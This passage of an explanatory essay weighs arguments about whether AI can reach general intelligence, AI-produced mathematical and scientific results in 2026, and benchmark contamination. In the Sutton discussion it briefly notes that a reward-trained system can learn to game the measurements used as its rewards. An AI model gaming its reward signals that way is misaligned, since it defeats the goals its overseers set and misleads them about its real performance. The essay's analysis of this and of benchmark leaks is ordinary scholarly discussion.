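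Guerzhoy considers repairing the proof by arguing that people *can* behave like a hash function, since a patient person could compute one with pencil and paper, but sees two difficulties. The procedure may be easy to learn if the examples include the person's working. Without the working, the task becomes artificial, like predicting messages in a secret code whose key has been deliberately hidden. Nobody expects a learner to do that, and people can't do it either.

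Guerzhoy's reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. Van Rooij and Guest restate the theorem as an established result without answering the reply. They allow that AI systems may mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks", and they might count ImageNet as one. But this doesn't rescue the proof, because no step in it separates well-circumscribed tasks from general ones.

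The claim that existing systems fail even Dr Ingenia's easy exam is also questionable. If a reply is 100 characters long, using 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^143 possible replies, and nearly all of them are gibberish. A chatbot that usually gives a sensible answer to an ordinary question is therefore doing far better than chance. A defender of the theorem could answer that performance must collapse as situations become longer and more complicated. It may, but the theorem doesn't show this for human behaviour or give a length at which it would happen.

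### Children and luck

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds a puzzle for critics who think that people are physical and that no physical process can feasibly produce human-level language. Since the Earth did produce creatures that talk, either the assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast methods is false, or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. Guerzhoy would rather question the assumption.

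This argument is a little hasty, because evolution had billions of years and a whole planet, and it didn't have to match a behaviour specified beforehand. Van Rooij and colleagues could say that evolution never faced Dr Ingenia's problem.

Children are a more direct difficulty for this case. A child learns to talk, and to do much else, from a few years of examples, because her brain treats some patterns as more likely than others. Researchers call such a built-in preference an inductive bias. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had one too, because they were designed on the assumption that a shape means the same thing wherever it appears in a picture. An inductive bias that suits the problem can make an otherwise hopeless search for the right pattern easy.

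The theorem therefore leaves open whether training can produce AGI in practice, as Guerzhoy accepts. Nobody has proved that training will succeed, and we might never find inductive biases good enough for AGI. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that companies have no proof when they call AGI inevitable. But engineers rarely have proof that their projects will work, so the lack of proof doesn't make the project hopeless.

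### What text leaves out

The critics who think a part is missing are making claims about those biases or about the data. Two of them, Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, think text written by people is the wrong thing to learn from.

LeCun estimates that by the age of four, a child has taken in about as much data through her eyes as there is in all the text used to train a large LLM, or about 10^14 bytes. She has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and her eyes send her brain roughly two megabytes a second. Much of what she has learned by seeing is so obvious that hardly anyone writes it down. For example, a cup falls if you push it off a table, and it still exists when it rolls under the sofa.

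In a 2022 paper, LeCun proposed that a machine needs a *world model*, a part that predicts what would happen if the machine took a given action. The machine could then test a plan inside the model before acting, as people do when they decide not to put a cup near the edge of a table. Predicting every pixel of a video doesn't work well for this, because most of the detail, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind, is unpredictable and doesn't matter. LeCun instead proposed a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a network that learns to summarise a scene and predicts only the next summary.

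Meta, where LeCun then worked, tested the idea in 2025 with a model called V-JEPA 2. After training on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, the model could direct robot arms to pick up objects and put them down in laboratories it had not seen. This is good evidence that summaries of video are useful for planning, though such tasks are a small part of general intelligence.

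LeCun also argues that LLMs must fail at long answers. Suppose that each token has a 0.1% chance of being a mistake that ruins the answer. An answer of 1,000 tokens then has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of avoiding such a mistake, and an answer of 10,000 tokens has about a 0.005% chance. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that mistakes are independent and that nothing can undo them. A model that checks its work can go back and correct an error, as a person does when a long calculation gives a silly result.

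On Guerzhoy's reading, LeCun's main argument is about whether a large network can learn a world model from text, not whether it could contain one. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument in 2020, using a specific example. They gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals", saw it fail to finish the sentence properly, and concluded that the problem was beyond any pure language model. Guerzhoy suggests that GPT-3, which came out the same year, refuted them. Arithmetic is an easy case, since text is full of sums and a computer can handle numbers without physically interacting with the world. But the example still shows the risk of inferring that text can't teach something because one model hasn't learned it.

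Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, objects that LLMs learn what people say rather than what happens. If a model predicts that a person would recommend a certain route, more text can test that prediction, but not whether the route leads anywhere. Sutton would build an agent that has goals, acts, sees the consequences and keeps learning for as long as it runs. In a 2025 essay with David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, he predicted an "era of experience" in which agents would learn mostly from data they generated themselves.

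AlphaZero shows how well this can work, but a chess game ends with a clear result, which most activities in life lack. Silver and Sutton suggest using measurements from the world as rewards. A system that helps someone get fit, for example, might use their heart rate, sleep and step count. A system can learn to game these measurements like any others, so somebody still has to choose and adjust them carefully.

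LeCun and Sutton both accept learning from data in general. LeCun wants to add video, and Sutton wants data from the agent's own actions. They object to the kind of data companies have mostly trained their models on, and companies can change that.

### Putting some logic back

Gary Marcus and François Chollet want a larger change. Both would bring back explicit symbols like those AI's founders relied on, though in different ways.

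Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks have trouble with rules that apply to anything whatsoever. One of his experiments trained a small network to copy binary numbers. Every number in the training examples was even, so every one ended in 0:

- 0010 → 0010
- 0110 → 0110
- 1010 → 1010

Most people would guess that the rule is "copy the number", and would answer 1111 when given 1111. The network tended to output 1110, because it had learned each digit of the output separately and the last digit was always 0 in the training examples.

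An ordinary program avoids this by using a variable, such as x, that can stand for any number, with the instruction "output x". Marcus thinks general intelligence needs variables and rules that operate on them. He would combine these with neural networks in a hybrid called *neurosymbolic* AI. The networks would handle perception and other tasks where rules do badly, and the symbolic part would do the reasoning.

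The example is weaker evidence against current models, because a transformer can copy a symbol without learning each position separately. But the carrying errors of the language model that added ten-digit numbers show a milder version of the problem. Guerzhoy notes that Marcus could mean either that present networks can't represent symbolic reasoning or that it would take them an infeasible amount of computing. The addition errors support neither claim, but suggest that the network has learned something like the rule, in a less reliable form than a person could have written.

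Chollet thinks that LLMs mostly apply patterns they already have, and that they lack the ability to put together a new procedure for a new problem. His textbook *Deep Learning with Python* describes LLM maintenance as "a constant game of whack-a-mole", in which more than 25,000 people work full time reviewing failures and supplying better answers. One example is the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle in which a game show contestant trying to win a car should switch doors after the host opens one. LLMs tended to answer "switch" even when the puzzle had been changed so that this answer no longer applied. If the doors were made of glass, for example, the contestant could see the car and pick that door. According to the book, developers patched particular prompts, but small changes to the wording made the models fail again.

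Chollet's remedy is to search for a program. Suppose the machine has 100 basic operations, such as "rotate the picture" or "count the red squares", and the solution to a puzzle uses six of them in order. There are 100^6, or a trillion, programs to try. Now suppose that a neural network, serving as something like intuition, selects five promising operations at each step. That leaves only 5^6, or 15,625, programs, and a computer can check each one against the puzzle's examples in moments.

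Chollet and Marcus differ in how much logic they would have people prescribe. In Chollet's scheme, people may write the basic operations and the search method, but the machine finds the program that solves the puzzle. On the task-level reading, such a system has no prescribed logic for that puzzle, although its solution is an explicit list of steps that people can read. Marcus is closer to the old approach of prescribing logic, because he would also let people supply some of the rules and background knowledge.

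This part of Marcus's plan conflicts with Sutton's argument in "The Bitter Lesson", a short essay from 2019. Sutton argued that AI researchers had repeatedly tried to build in their own knowledge, and that general methods that use more computing power had repeatedly beaten those attempts. He named learning and search as two such methods, so his argument counts more against hand-written knowledge than against Chollet, whose remedy is a kind of search.

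| Critic | Missing part | Remedy | What people would still write |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | A model of how the physical world behaves | Learn to predict summaries of video, then plan with the predictions | The design of the network and the objectives |
| Sutton | Goals, and learning from the consequences of actions | Agents that act and keep learning | The learning rule and a source of reward |
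| Marcus | Variables and rules that apply to anything | Neural networks joined to symbolic reasoning | Symbolic operations, and some rules and knowledge |
| Chollet | The ability to assemble a new program for a new problem | Program search guided by a neural network | The search method and perhaps the basic operations |

The four can't all be right that their own part is *the* missing one, though several parts could be missing at once. If the theorem about Dr Ingenia did apply to human behaviour, it would also rule out any of the remedies that aimed to reproduce that behaviour, because it holds whatever method the engineer uses.

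### A survey from early 2025

Doubts of this kind were common among researchers. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report with a survey of 475 people, in which 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. About two thirds of the respondents worked at universities and about a fifth in company research.

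People chose whether to answer the survey, so it doesn't measure the opinion of the whole field. University researchers also have less access to the largest models than company staff do, but less to gain from optimism about them. The wording matters even more, because the question was about "current" approaches. Someone who expected AGI within five years thanks to one new idea could consistently have answered "very unlikely". The answers also date from early 2025, and the approaches have changed since then.

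### Whether the target has moved

The chatbots that these critics first attacked predicted the next word and did little else. Developers now also train models with rewards, connect them to tools, and let them try several approaches before they answer. Many models can also take in images and sound. Some of these additions look a lot like what the critics asked for.

When OpenAI's o3 model did unexpectedly well on Chollet's first set of ARC-AGI puzzles in December 2024, he called it a genuine breakthrough. He suggested that o3 was searching through possible chains of reasoning, which would make it a form of program search that uses sentences instead of code. He also said it wasn't AGI, because it still failed some puzzles that people find easy. The organisation he co-founded has kept making new puzzles. GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on the latest set, ARC-AGI-3, show how much can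 depend on the software built around a model.

In 2025 Marcus argued that models which write and run computer code are neurosymbolic systems, whatever their makers call them, and he treats their use of tools as a vindication. He has a point, because a program that runs code follows exact rules about variables. But the model learns in training when to write a program and what to put in it, so people prescribed only the programming language and not the procedure for the task. Marcus hasn't concluded that the problem is solved, and in September 2026 he answered Nvidia's announcement of AGI with the list of tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage.

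Sutton told Patel in September 2025 that LLMs were a dead end. Training with rewards answers part of his objection, since a model that attempts a proof and is told whether the proof is correct is learning from consequences. It doesn't answer the rest, because a released model normally keeps the same weights however many conversations it has, while the agent Sutton describes would go on learning from each one.

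LeCun has changed his position least. He left Meta around the end of 2025 and started a company, AMI Labs, to build world models. In 2026 he and other researchers proposed replacing the goal of AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence. A model that can book a tennis court on a website has learned from some consequences of its actions, but we can infer little from that about whether it could carry a tray of drinks across a room.

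These additions make the argument harder to settle. If a system with tools succeeds, Marcus can credit the tools, while someone who believes in scaling can credit the larger model that learned to use them. Engineers can partly separate the two effects by running the same model with and without a tool, or by giving the same tool to a weaker model. If the weaker model does just as well, the tool accounts for most of the success.

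A model trained only to predict text may well never become an AGI, but companies no longer rely on such models alone. The stronger claim, that nothing built around such a model will become an AGI, would be a serious objection to what they are doing, but none of the four has established it. Chollet's complaint about patched prompts suggests testing it by giving these systems problems that nobody could have patched in advance.

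## Evidence on whether machines have produced anything new

Nobody can patch a model's answer to an open problem in mathematics, because nobody knows the answer. AI systems solved many open problems in 2026, including some famous ones. Whether those solutions count as something new depends on how the term is defined.

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden gave one of the best-known accounts in her book *The Creative Mind* (1990), which describes three kinds of creativity:

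- Combination puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists pictured the atom as a tiny solar system.
- Exploration finds something new within rules that people already accept. A composer who writes a new fugue is exploring.
- Transformation changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that made no sense before. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and found geometries in which the angles of a triangle don't add up to 180 degrees.

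Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A child who notices that 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and guesses that adding up the odd numbers in order from 1 always gives a square, has had an idea that is new to them, although the ancient Greeks had it first.

Three questions help in judging whether a machine has produced something new. The first is whether anybody already knew the result, since the machine may only have reproduced it from memory. The second is how much people steered the machine, since they deserve most of the credit if they did most of the thinking. The third is whether anyone can check that the result is correct, since novelty alone is easy to achieve and even a page of random letters is almost certainly new.

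### Move 37

The most famous early case is a move in the board game Go, played by AlphaGo, a DeepMind program and a predecessor of AlphaZero, in its March 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which professionals thought gave the opponent too much territory at that stage. Some commentators took it for a mistake. The part of AlphaGo that DeepMind had trained to predict human moves estimated the chance of a person playing there at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo chose the move because its search and its practice against itself favoured it. It won the game, and the match by four games to one.

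Nobody told AlphaGo to make that move, and the experts' surprise suggests that the idea was new to them. Winning the game doesn't prove the move was good, because a player can win despite some bad moves. In Boden's terms, the move was exploration, since the rules of Go did not change. AlphaGo could only play Go, so a machine can produce something new without being at all general.

### Walking around a polytope

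The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in November 2026 is a much stronger case. The conjecture concerns a practical problem. Suppose a workshop makes chairs and tables from a limited supply of wood and labour. On a graph with chairs along one axis and tables along the other, each limit is a straight line, and the plans that respect all the limits fill a polygon. At least one of the most profitable plans lies at a corner. With three products the plans fill a solid with flat sides, and with a thousand they fill a thousand-dimensional shape. Mathematicians call such shapes polytopes and their flat sides facets. Finding the best corner is called linear programming, and a standard way to do it, the simplex method, moves from corner to corner along the edges.

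The length of the walk depends on the shape. A polytope's diameter is the number of edges on the shortest route between the two corners that are furthest apart. In 1957 Warren Hirsch asked whether a polytope with n facets in d dimensions always has a diameter of at most n − d. A cube has 6 facets in 3 dimensions and a diameter of 3, so it meets this limit exactly. The limit would be very useful because it can be far smaller than the number of corners. A cube in 100 dimensions has about 10^30 corners but a diameter of 100.

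Francisco Santos disproved the Hirsch conjecture in 2010 with a polytope in 43 dimensions. But the examples from this work exceeded the limit by only about 5%, so researchers turned to a weaker conjecture, that the diameter never exceeds some polynomial in n and d, such as n³ or n²⁰d⁵. If the weaker conjecture were false, no version of the simplex method that walks along edges could be fast in every case.

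According to Huiberts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, some experts expected the polynomial Hirsch conjecture to be true, others expected it to be false, and most wouldn't have bet either way. In February 2026, *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* still called it "the central open problem in this area". A model is therefore very unlikely to have found the answer in its training data.

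On 24 November OpenAI published a 57-page disproof by an unnamed internal model. The model constructed families of polytopes whose diameter eventually outgrows every fixed power of the number of facets. This may happen only at enormous sizes. For example, n^(log₂ n) also outgrows every fixed power of n, but at n = 1,024 it equals n¹⁰, far less than n¹⁰⁰, and it doesn't overtake n¹⁰⁰ until n passes 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10^30. OpenAI's polytopes are larger still. Huiberts asked an AI for the size of the smallest one, and it answered 10^(10^19) dimensions, which is a 1 followed by ten billion billion zeros.

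The model proved more than the conjecture required. Suppose you can also move in one step between any two corners of the same face. On a cube, these shortcuts across the square faces reduce the diameter from 3 to 2. OpenAI's result holds even with shortcuts across faces of many dimensions, as long as the number of dimensions grows slowly enough compared with n. Huiberts, who works on linear programming, calls this "remarkably strong".

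### Who supplied what

People supplied the question, the definitions and a good deal of earlier work. In 2010 the mathematician Gil Kalai ran Polymath3, a public online project in which mathematicians tried and failed to settle the conjecture. The training data of a model trained on the internet quite possibly includes their discussion. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) states a version of the new theorem in which the polytopes have exactly twice as many facets as dimensions. The polytope in Santos's counterexample also had this property, and Victor Klee and David Walkup had shown in 1967 why that case is the one to study.

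The model supplied the construction and the proof, but Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, reports that OpenAI has not disclosed the computing time, the instructions the model received or how far researchers guided it. OpenAI disclosed more about a batch of 722 papers that it released in October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that nearly every one came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The Hirsch proof may have been produced the same way, but that is a guess.

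OpenAI also wrote the disproof in Lean, so we can be much more confident that it is correct. Lean is a programming language for proofs, and a small program at its core checks that every step follows from the axioms or earlier steps. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the conjecture they had in mind, but the statement is far shorter than the proof. Huiberts had not looked at the proof when she wrote about it, and believed the result because of the Lean certificate.

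Her praise is therefore for the theorem, not the idea behind it. Kalai wrote that he was "especially happy" to see the progress. OpenAI settled the problem from his other Polymath project on the same day. He added that a colleague, Jesús De Loera, was planning an online seminar to study the results on linear programming. Until experts have studied the construction in this way, nobody can say with much confidence whether it depends on a new concept or on a very clever use of old ones. It was certainly exploration in Boden's sense, because it answered a question within the existing rules of geometry.

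### More results from 2026

OpenAI's internal model also found a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, described in a 58-page paper released with the Hirsch disproof. Leonid Khachiyan had shown in 1979 that linear programs can be solved reasonably fast, but the number of arithmetic steps in his method grows with the number of digits in the data. Suppose the workshop starts weighing its wood to the nearest gram instead of the nearest kilogram. With longer numbers, each multiplication takes more work under any method, but Khachiyan's may also need *more* multiplications. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the limit on the number of steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Stephen Smale included finding one for linear programming in his 1998 list of problems for the next century. The Hirsch disproof implies that the new algorithm can't work just by walking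 along the edges of the polytope.

Four days earlier Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, while the estimate gives about 78,628, an error of 130. The hypothesis implies that such errors never grow much faster than the square root of that value, which here is 1,000.

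MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's own account of the collaboration, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. If that's right, the proof began as combination in Boden's sense, and he and Claude share the credit. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which develop Lean and its mathematical library, endorsed it the next day.

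Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that Alpöge puts the proof's length at more than 250,000 pages. Brumfiel (2026), in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, asks whether anyone will ever understand it. Understanding matters a great deal to mathematicians, who usually want to know why something is true, but it matters less to whether the result is new, since nobody had a proof before and now there is one.

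In another collaboration, Alpöge and Anthropic's model Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture in July with a counterexample only 216 characters long, as The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports. The conjecture, which had been open since 1939, concerns formulas that turn one list of numbers into another. An example is (x, y) → (x + y², y), which can be reversed by keeping the second number and subtracting its square from the first. The conjecture was that every polynomial formula passing a certain test can be reversed by another polynomial formula. A computer algebra program can quickly verify that the counterexample passes the test but can't be reversed by a polynomial formula.

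In September, OpenAI's internal model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for flowing liquids always have smooth solutions. GPT-6 Astra put the proof into a form that a computer could check. Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis are both among the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems. In October, TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) counted five of the seven as still open, which treats Navier–Stokes as solved. It also reported that OpenAI had spent millions of dollars on computing for the project. Harrison Dupré notes that by November the solution had led to a controversy about credit.

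By comparison, the October papers took little computation. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium chatbot service. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the successful papers into 372 families of related results, so very roughly one attempt in ten succeeded. The evidence for these results is more uneven. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of 103 of the families, marks those with Lean versions, and OpenAI warns that some of the others "could have issues".

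Cryptography has produced a similar case. HAWK, a method for signing digital documents, was a candidate to become a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Each bit of key strength doubles an attacker's work, so a drop from 128 bits to 64 would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. The search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, which is a good sign that the attack was both correct and new to them. It is harder to tell from outside how much of the thinking the researcher did.

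### The enzyme

In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. But Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had already shared with Claude, CNN reported in October.

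There are at least three ways this could have happened:

1. The Copenhagen team's conversations reached the agents, either through training or through Anthropic's staff. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't read them.
2. People at Anthropic steered the search towards the right place. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it likelier that people had guided the agents more than Anthropic suggested.
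3. The agents found the system independently. People often make the same discovery separately, as Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace did with natural selection, and two teams looking for similar things in similar data can easily find the same one.

If Mestre is right about the match, the finding wasn't new in history on any of these accounts. Only the last account would make it new to Claude in the way the sum of odd numbers is new to the child. Biologists also didn't know in early October what the enzyme system does, so the finding's importance was unclear.

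The same doubt could arise about mathematics, since mathematicians also show chatbots unfinished work. But it's much harder to believe that someone had disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture and shared the disproof only with a chatbot.

| Result | Creativity it shows, at the least | Weakest point as evidence of machine novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Move 37 | Exploration | A win doesn't prove that one move was good |
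| Polynomial Hirsch conjecture | Exploration | OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much people steered |
| Linear programming algorithm | Exploration | The same |
| Riemann hypothesis | Combination | A mathematician guided the search |
| Attack on HAWK | Exploration | A researcher worked with the model throughout |
| Enzyme system | Exploration, if the agents found it themselves | Another team may have had it first |

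### The missing spark

Goertzel told Musser that Astra lacks a creative spark and does nothing he couldn't do himself. He was describing his own use of the model, and he may be right about that. But a stronger internal model produced OpenAI's proofs, and it's hard to see how his remark could apply to those. If an able person could disprove the polynomial Hirsch conjecture with a bit more time, somebody would probably have done it during Polymath3.

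In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026) calls the model impressive but suspects that it performs best in "verifiable domains", where a computer can tell whether an answer is right. Every strong case in this section comes from such a domain, and the weakest case, the enzyme, is much harder to check. This pattern may arise partly because good evidence is easier to get in those domains. A machine might have had an original idea in history or philosophy, but nobody could check it with Lean, so it would be poor evidence. Still, training with rewards does work best where answers are easy to check, so the machines probably do perform better in those domains, as Marcus suspects.

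### Is it all recombination?

The most common objection is that these systems only rearrange what people have already written. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses to OpenAI's October papers. Some of the best evidence for the objection comes from one of these mathematicians, Roman Sauer, who was stunned by the results. Sauer has a favourite trick of replacing a curved space with a different kind of object made of many layers. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, which Hannah Alpert extended in a later paper. He found the trick and both papers used in two of OpenAI's solutions, to problems that he said "could not be farther apart".

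Although the model reused a human idea, Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative". He also thinks mathematicians have only a few tricks each, which they apply again and again.

Most of the work in combining known techniques is choosing which ones to combine. Someone who knows 1,000 techniques can form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Nearly all of these combinations are useless for any given problem, and using the right one may still take a long and difficult proof. If a machine finds a useful combination that every expert has missed, the discovery is no less new because its parts were already known.

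Human discoveries would also fail a test that excluded recombination. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s by proving part of an older conjecture about curves. Gerhard Frey had suggested that the conjecture implied the theorem, and Kenneth Ribet had proved that it did. Mathematicians still consider Wiles's proof original. The mathematicians who created non-Euclidean geometry also started from Euclid's assumptions and changed one of them.

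Assigning credit among people can be just as difficult. Ziegler's essay "Who solved the Hirsch conjecture?" (2012) reprints Hirsch's original question, which is about a "convex region" with no stated requirement that it be bounded. Klee and Walkup found an unbounded counterexample in 1967, so on a literal reading they answered the question 43 years before Santos, whom most people would credit.

One of OpenAI's October results was a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis. The number theorist Alex Kontorovich wrote that if a person had done it, it would be "an instant Fields Medal", the most famous prize in mathematics.

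Henry Wilton, another mathematician in the Proofs and Prompts collection, objects that OpenAI's models learned to reason by copying reasoning that mathematicians had published for free. He's right that the company is profiting from their work, and mathematicians have reason to resent it. But people also learn to reason from other people's proofs, so learning that way doesn't make the models' theorems less new.

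### Asking the questions

A narrower version of the objection, that machines combine and explore but don't transform anything, holds up much better. Hirsch, Riemann and other people posed the problems that AI solved in 2026, and people decided they were worth solving. Nicholas Williams, also in Proofs and Prompts' collection, says that mathematicians have to think about "what the good conjectures should be in the first place". Toby Ord similarly complains that AI has opened no new fields.

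This may change as people read the proofs. The computer scientist Hung Le had worked for more than a decade on two of the problems in the October batch, which concern distances in networks that can be drawn without crossing lines and in related networks. In *OpenAI Math Dump Hits My Home*, Le (2026) says he always believed these problems were unsolved because people lacked "a serious understanding" of such distances. He hadn't yet read the solutions, but hoped to find that understanding in them. If he does, the model will have found a concept that the experts were missing, which would be closer to transformation than anything in the table. A long and ingenious use of standard tools would instead support the doubters' view.

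Machines could be generally intelligent without ever transforming a field, since hardly any people transform one either, as Chen and his colleagues pointed out.

### Which claims survive

The popular form of Lovelace's objection, that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do, is false unless "order" is used very loosely. Nobody knew how to disprove the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. OpenAI's engineers knew how to train a model that could find a disproof, but they did not know what the disproof would be.

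The claim that no algorithm can exceed what was put into it is also hard to defend. Mappouras agreed in a podcast that solving a problem such as the Riemann hypothesis would show indisputable creativity, but he worried that a system might find someone else's proof online. In this case there was no such proof to find, though he could fairly say that Alpöge's guidance makes the creativity less than indisputable. He couldn't say the same of most of the October papers, if they did come from single prompts.

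The results also weaken the idea that new output distinguishes general AI from narrow AI with a prescribed logic, and a much older case weakens it further. In 1933 Herbert Robbins asked whether a certain set of three equations was enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Good mathematicians tried to answer the question and failed. In 1996 a program called EQP, by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory, proved that the equations were enough after searching for about eight days. People had written EQP's entire search method, so it had a prescribed logic even on the task-level reading. It was also extremely narrow, since it could only look for proofs about equations.

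These results barely affect other claims. Roli and colleagues say that a machine has no goals of its own, and people chose the goals in all these cases. Joscha Bach objects that models need far too much data, and a proof by a model trained on most of the internet does not weaken that objection. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by paid work, very little of which involves proving conjectures.

Landgrebe and Smith could also keep the more interesting version of their prediction, that machines will fail at kinds of problems their training did not cover. The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture was new, but it was a proof, and the model that found it had almost certainly trained on a huge number of proofs.

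## Evidence on how machines handle tasks they were not prepared for

To test that prediction, researchers need problems that a model's training did not cover. These are hard to find because companies train their models on much of the internet, and many test questions come from there too. A model may therefore score well because it has already seen the questions, just as a student who has seen the exam paper in advance can get full marks without understanding the subject.

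Researchers call it contamination when test questions or answers are in a model's training data. A model can also be prepared in less obvious ways. Its developers may have trained it on thousands of similar questions, or someone may have built software around it that suits the test.

### A programming exam that leaked

SWE-bench Verified was long the standard test of how well AI can program. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real bug in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives a description of the bug and the code from before it was fixed. It passes if its repair satisfies tests that it can't see.

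OpenAI helped create this version of the test in 2024, but its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advised other developers to stop using it. The company had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In one case, the hidden tests look for a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a programmer who fixed the fault correctly but chose another name would fail.

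That makes 82 flawed problems, or about 16% of the test. The other 362 problems are probably better, because OpenAI chose to audit the ones o3 had trouble solving. If the 82 are close to impossible, a model without inside knowledge should score no higher than about 84%. The best scores were already rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

Some models did know things that the task descriptions didn't tell them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required an option called "edit_only", which the description doesn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered roughly which release of the software had introduced the option. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from three companies about the test. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the official repair for a problem, including the line numbers, when given only the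 problem's ID number.

The flaws lower a model's score and the leaks raise it, so a score on SWE-bench Verified could be wrong in either direction.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro. Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026) reports that models that scored about 70% on the old test scored about 23% on the public part of the new one. The new problems are also much harder, so the whole drop can't be blamed on contamination. Their solutions change about 107 lines of code on average, while many of the old problems needed changes to only a line or two.

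Scores on the harder test then rose quickly. OpenAI reported 55.6% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and Anthropic reported 77.8% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. OpenAI searched for leaks and found far fewer in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. Difficulty therefore probably explains most of the original gap, though nobody has measured its share. The public problems have been online for more than a year, so newer models may have seen them too.

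### Puzzles with secret answers

François Chollet designed his ARC-AGI puzzles to make this kind of preparation useless. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the organisation that runs the test, ARC Prize, keeps the puzzles it uses for official scores private. A puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second. A simple one might go like this:

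1. In the first pair, a grid contains a red outline of a square. In the second grid of the pair, the inside of the square is yellow.
2. In the second pair, there are two red outlines, one with a gap in it. Only the complete one turns yellow inside.
3. The solver then gets a new grid with five outlines of different shapes, and must draw the grid that follows from it.

The second pair shows that not every outline gets filled. Most people would infer that the rule depends on whether the outline is closed, although two examples can't prove it.

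The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but needs more steps of reasoning. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's own account of the series, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an average puzzle takes people about 30 seconds in the first version and 300 seconds in the second.

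| Date | Version | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | A search through combinations of hand-written operations | About 20% |
| 2024 | 1 | Best competition score, by a system that also trained on each new puzzle's examples | 53.5% |
| December 2024 | 1 | OpenAI's o3 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing |
| 2025 | 2 | Competition winner | 24% |
| December 2025 | 2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
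| December 2025 | 2 | Gemini 3 Pro, inside software by the company Poetiq | 54% |
| December 2026 | 2 | Competition winner | 91.25% |

The two scores for commercial models in December 2025 come from ARC Prize, and the latest score comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because competition entries have to run offline on limited hardware.

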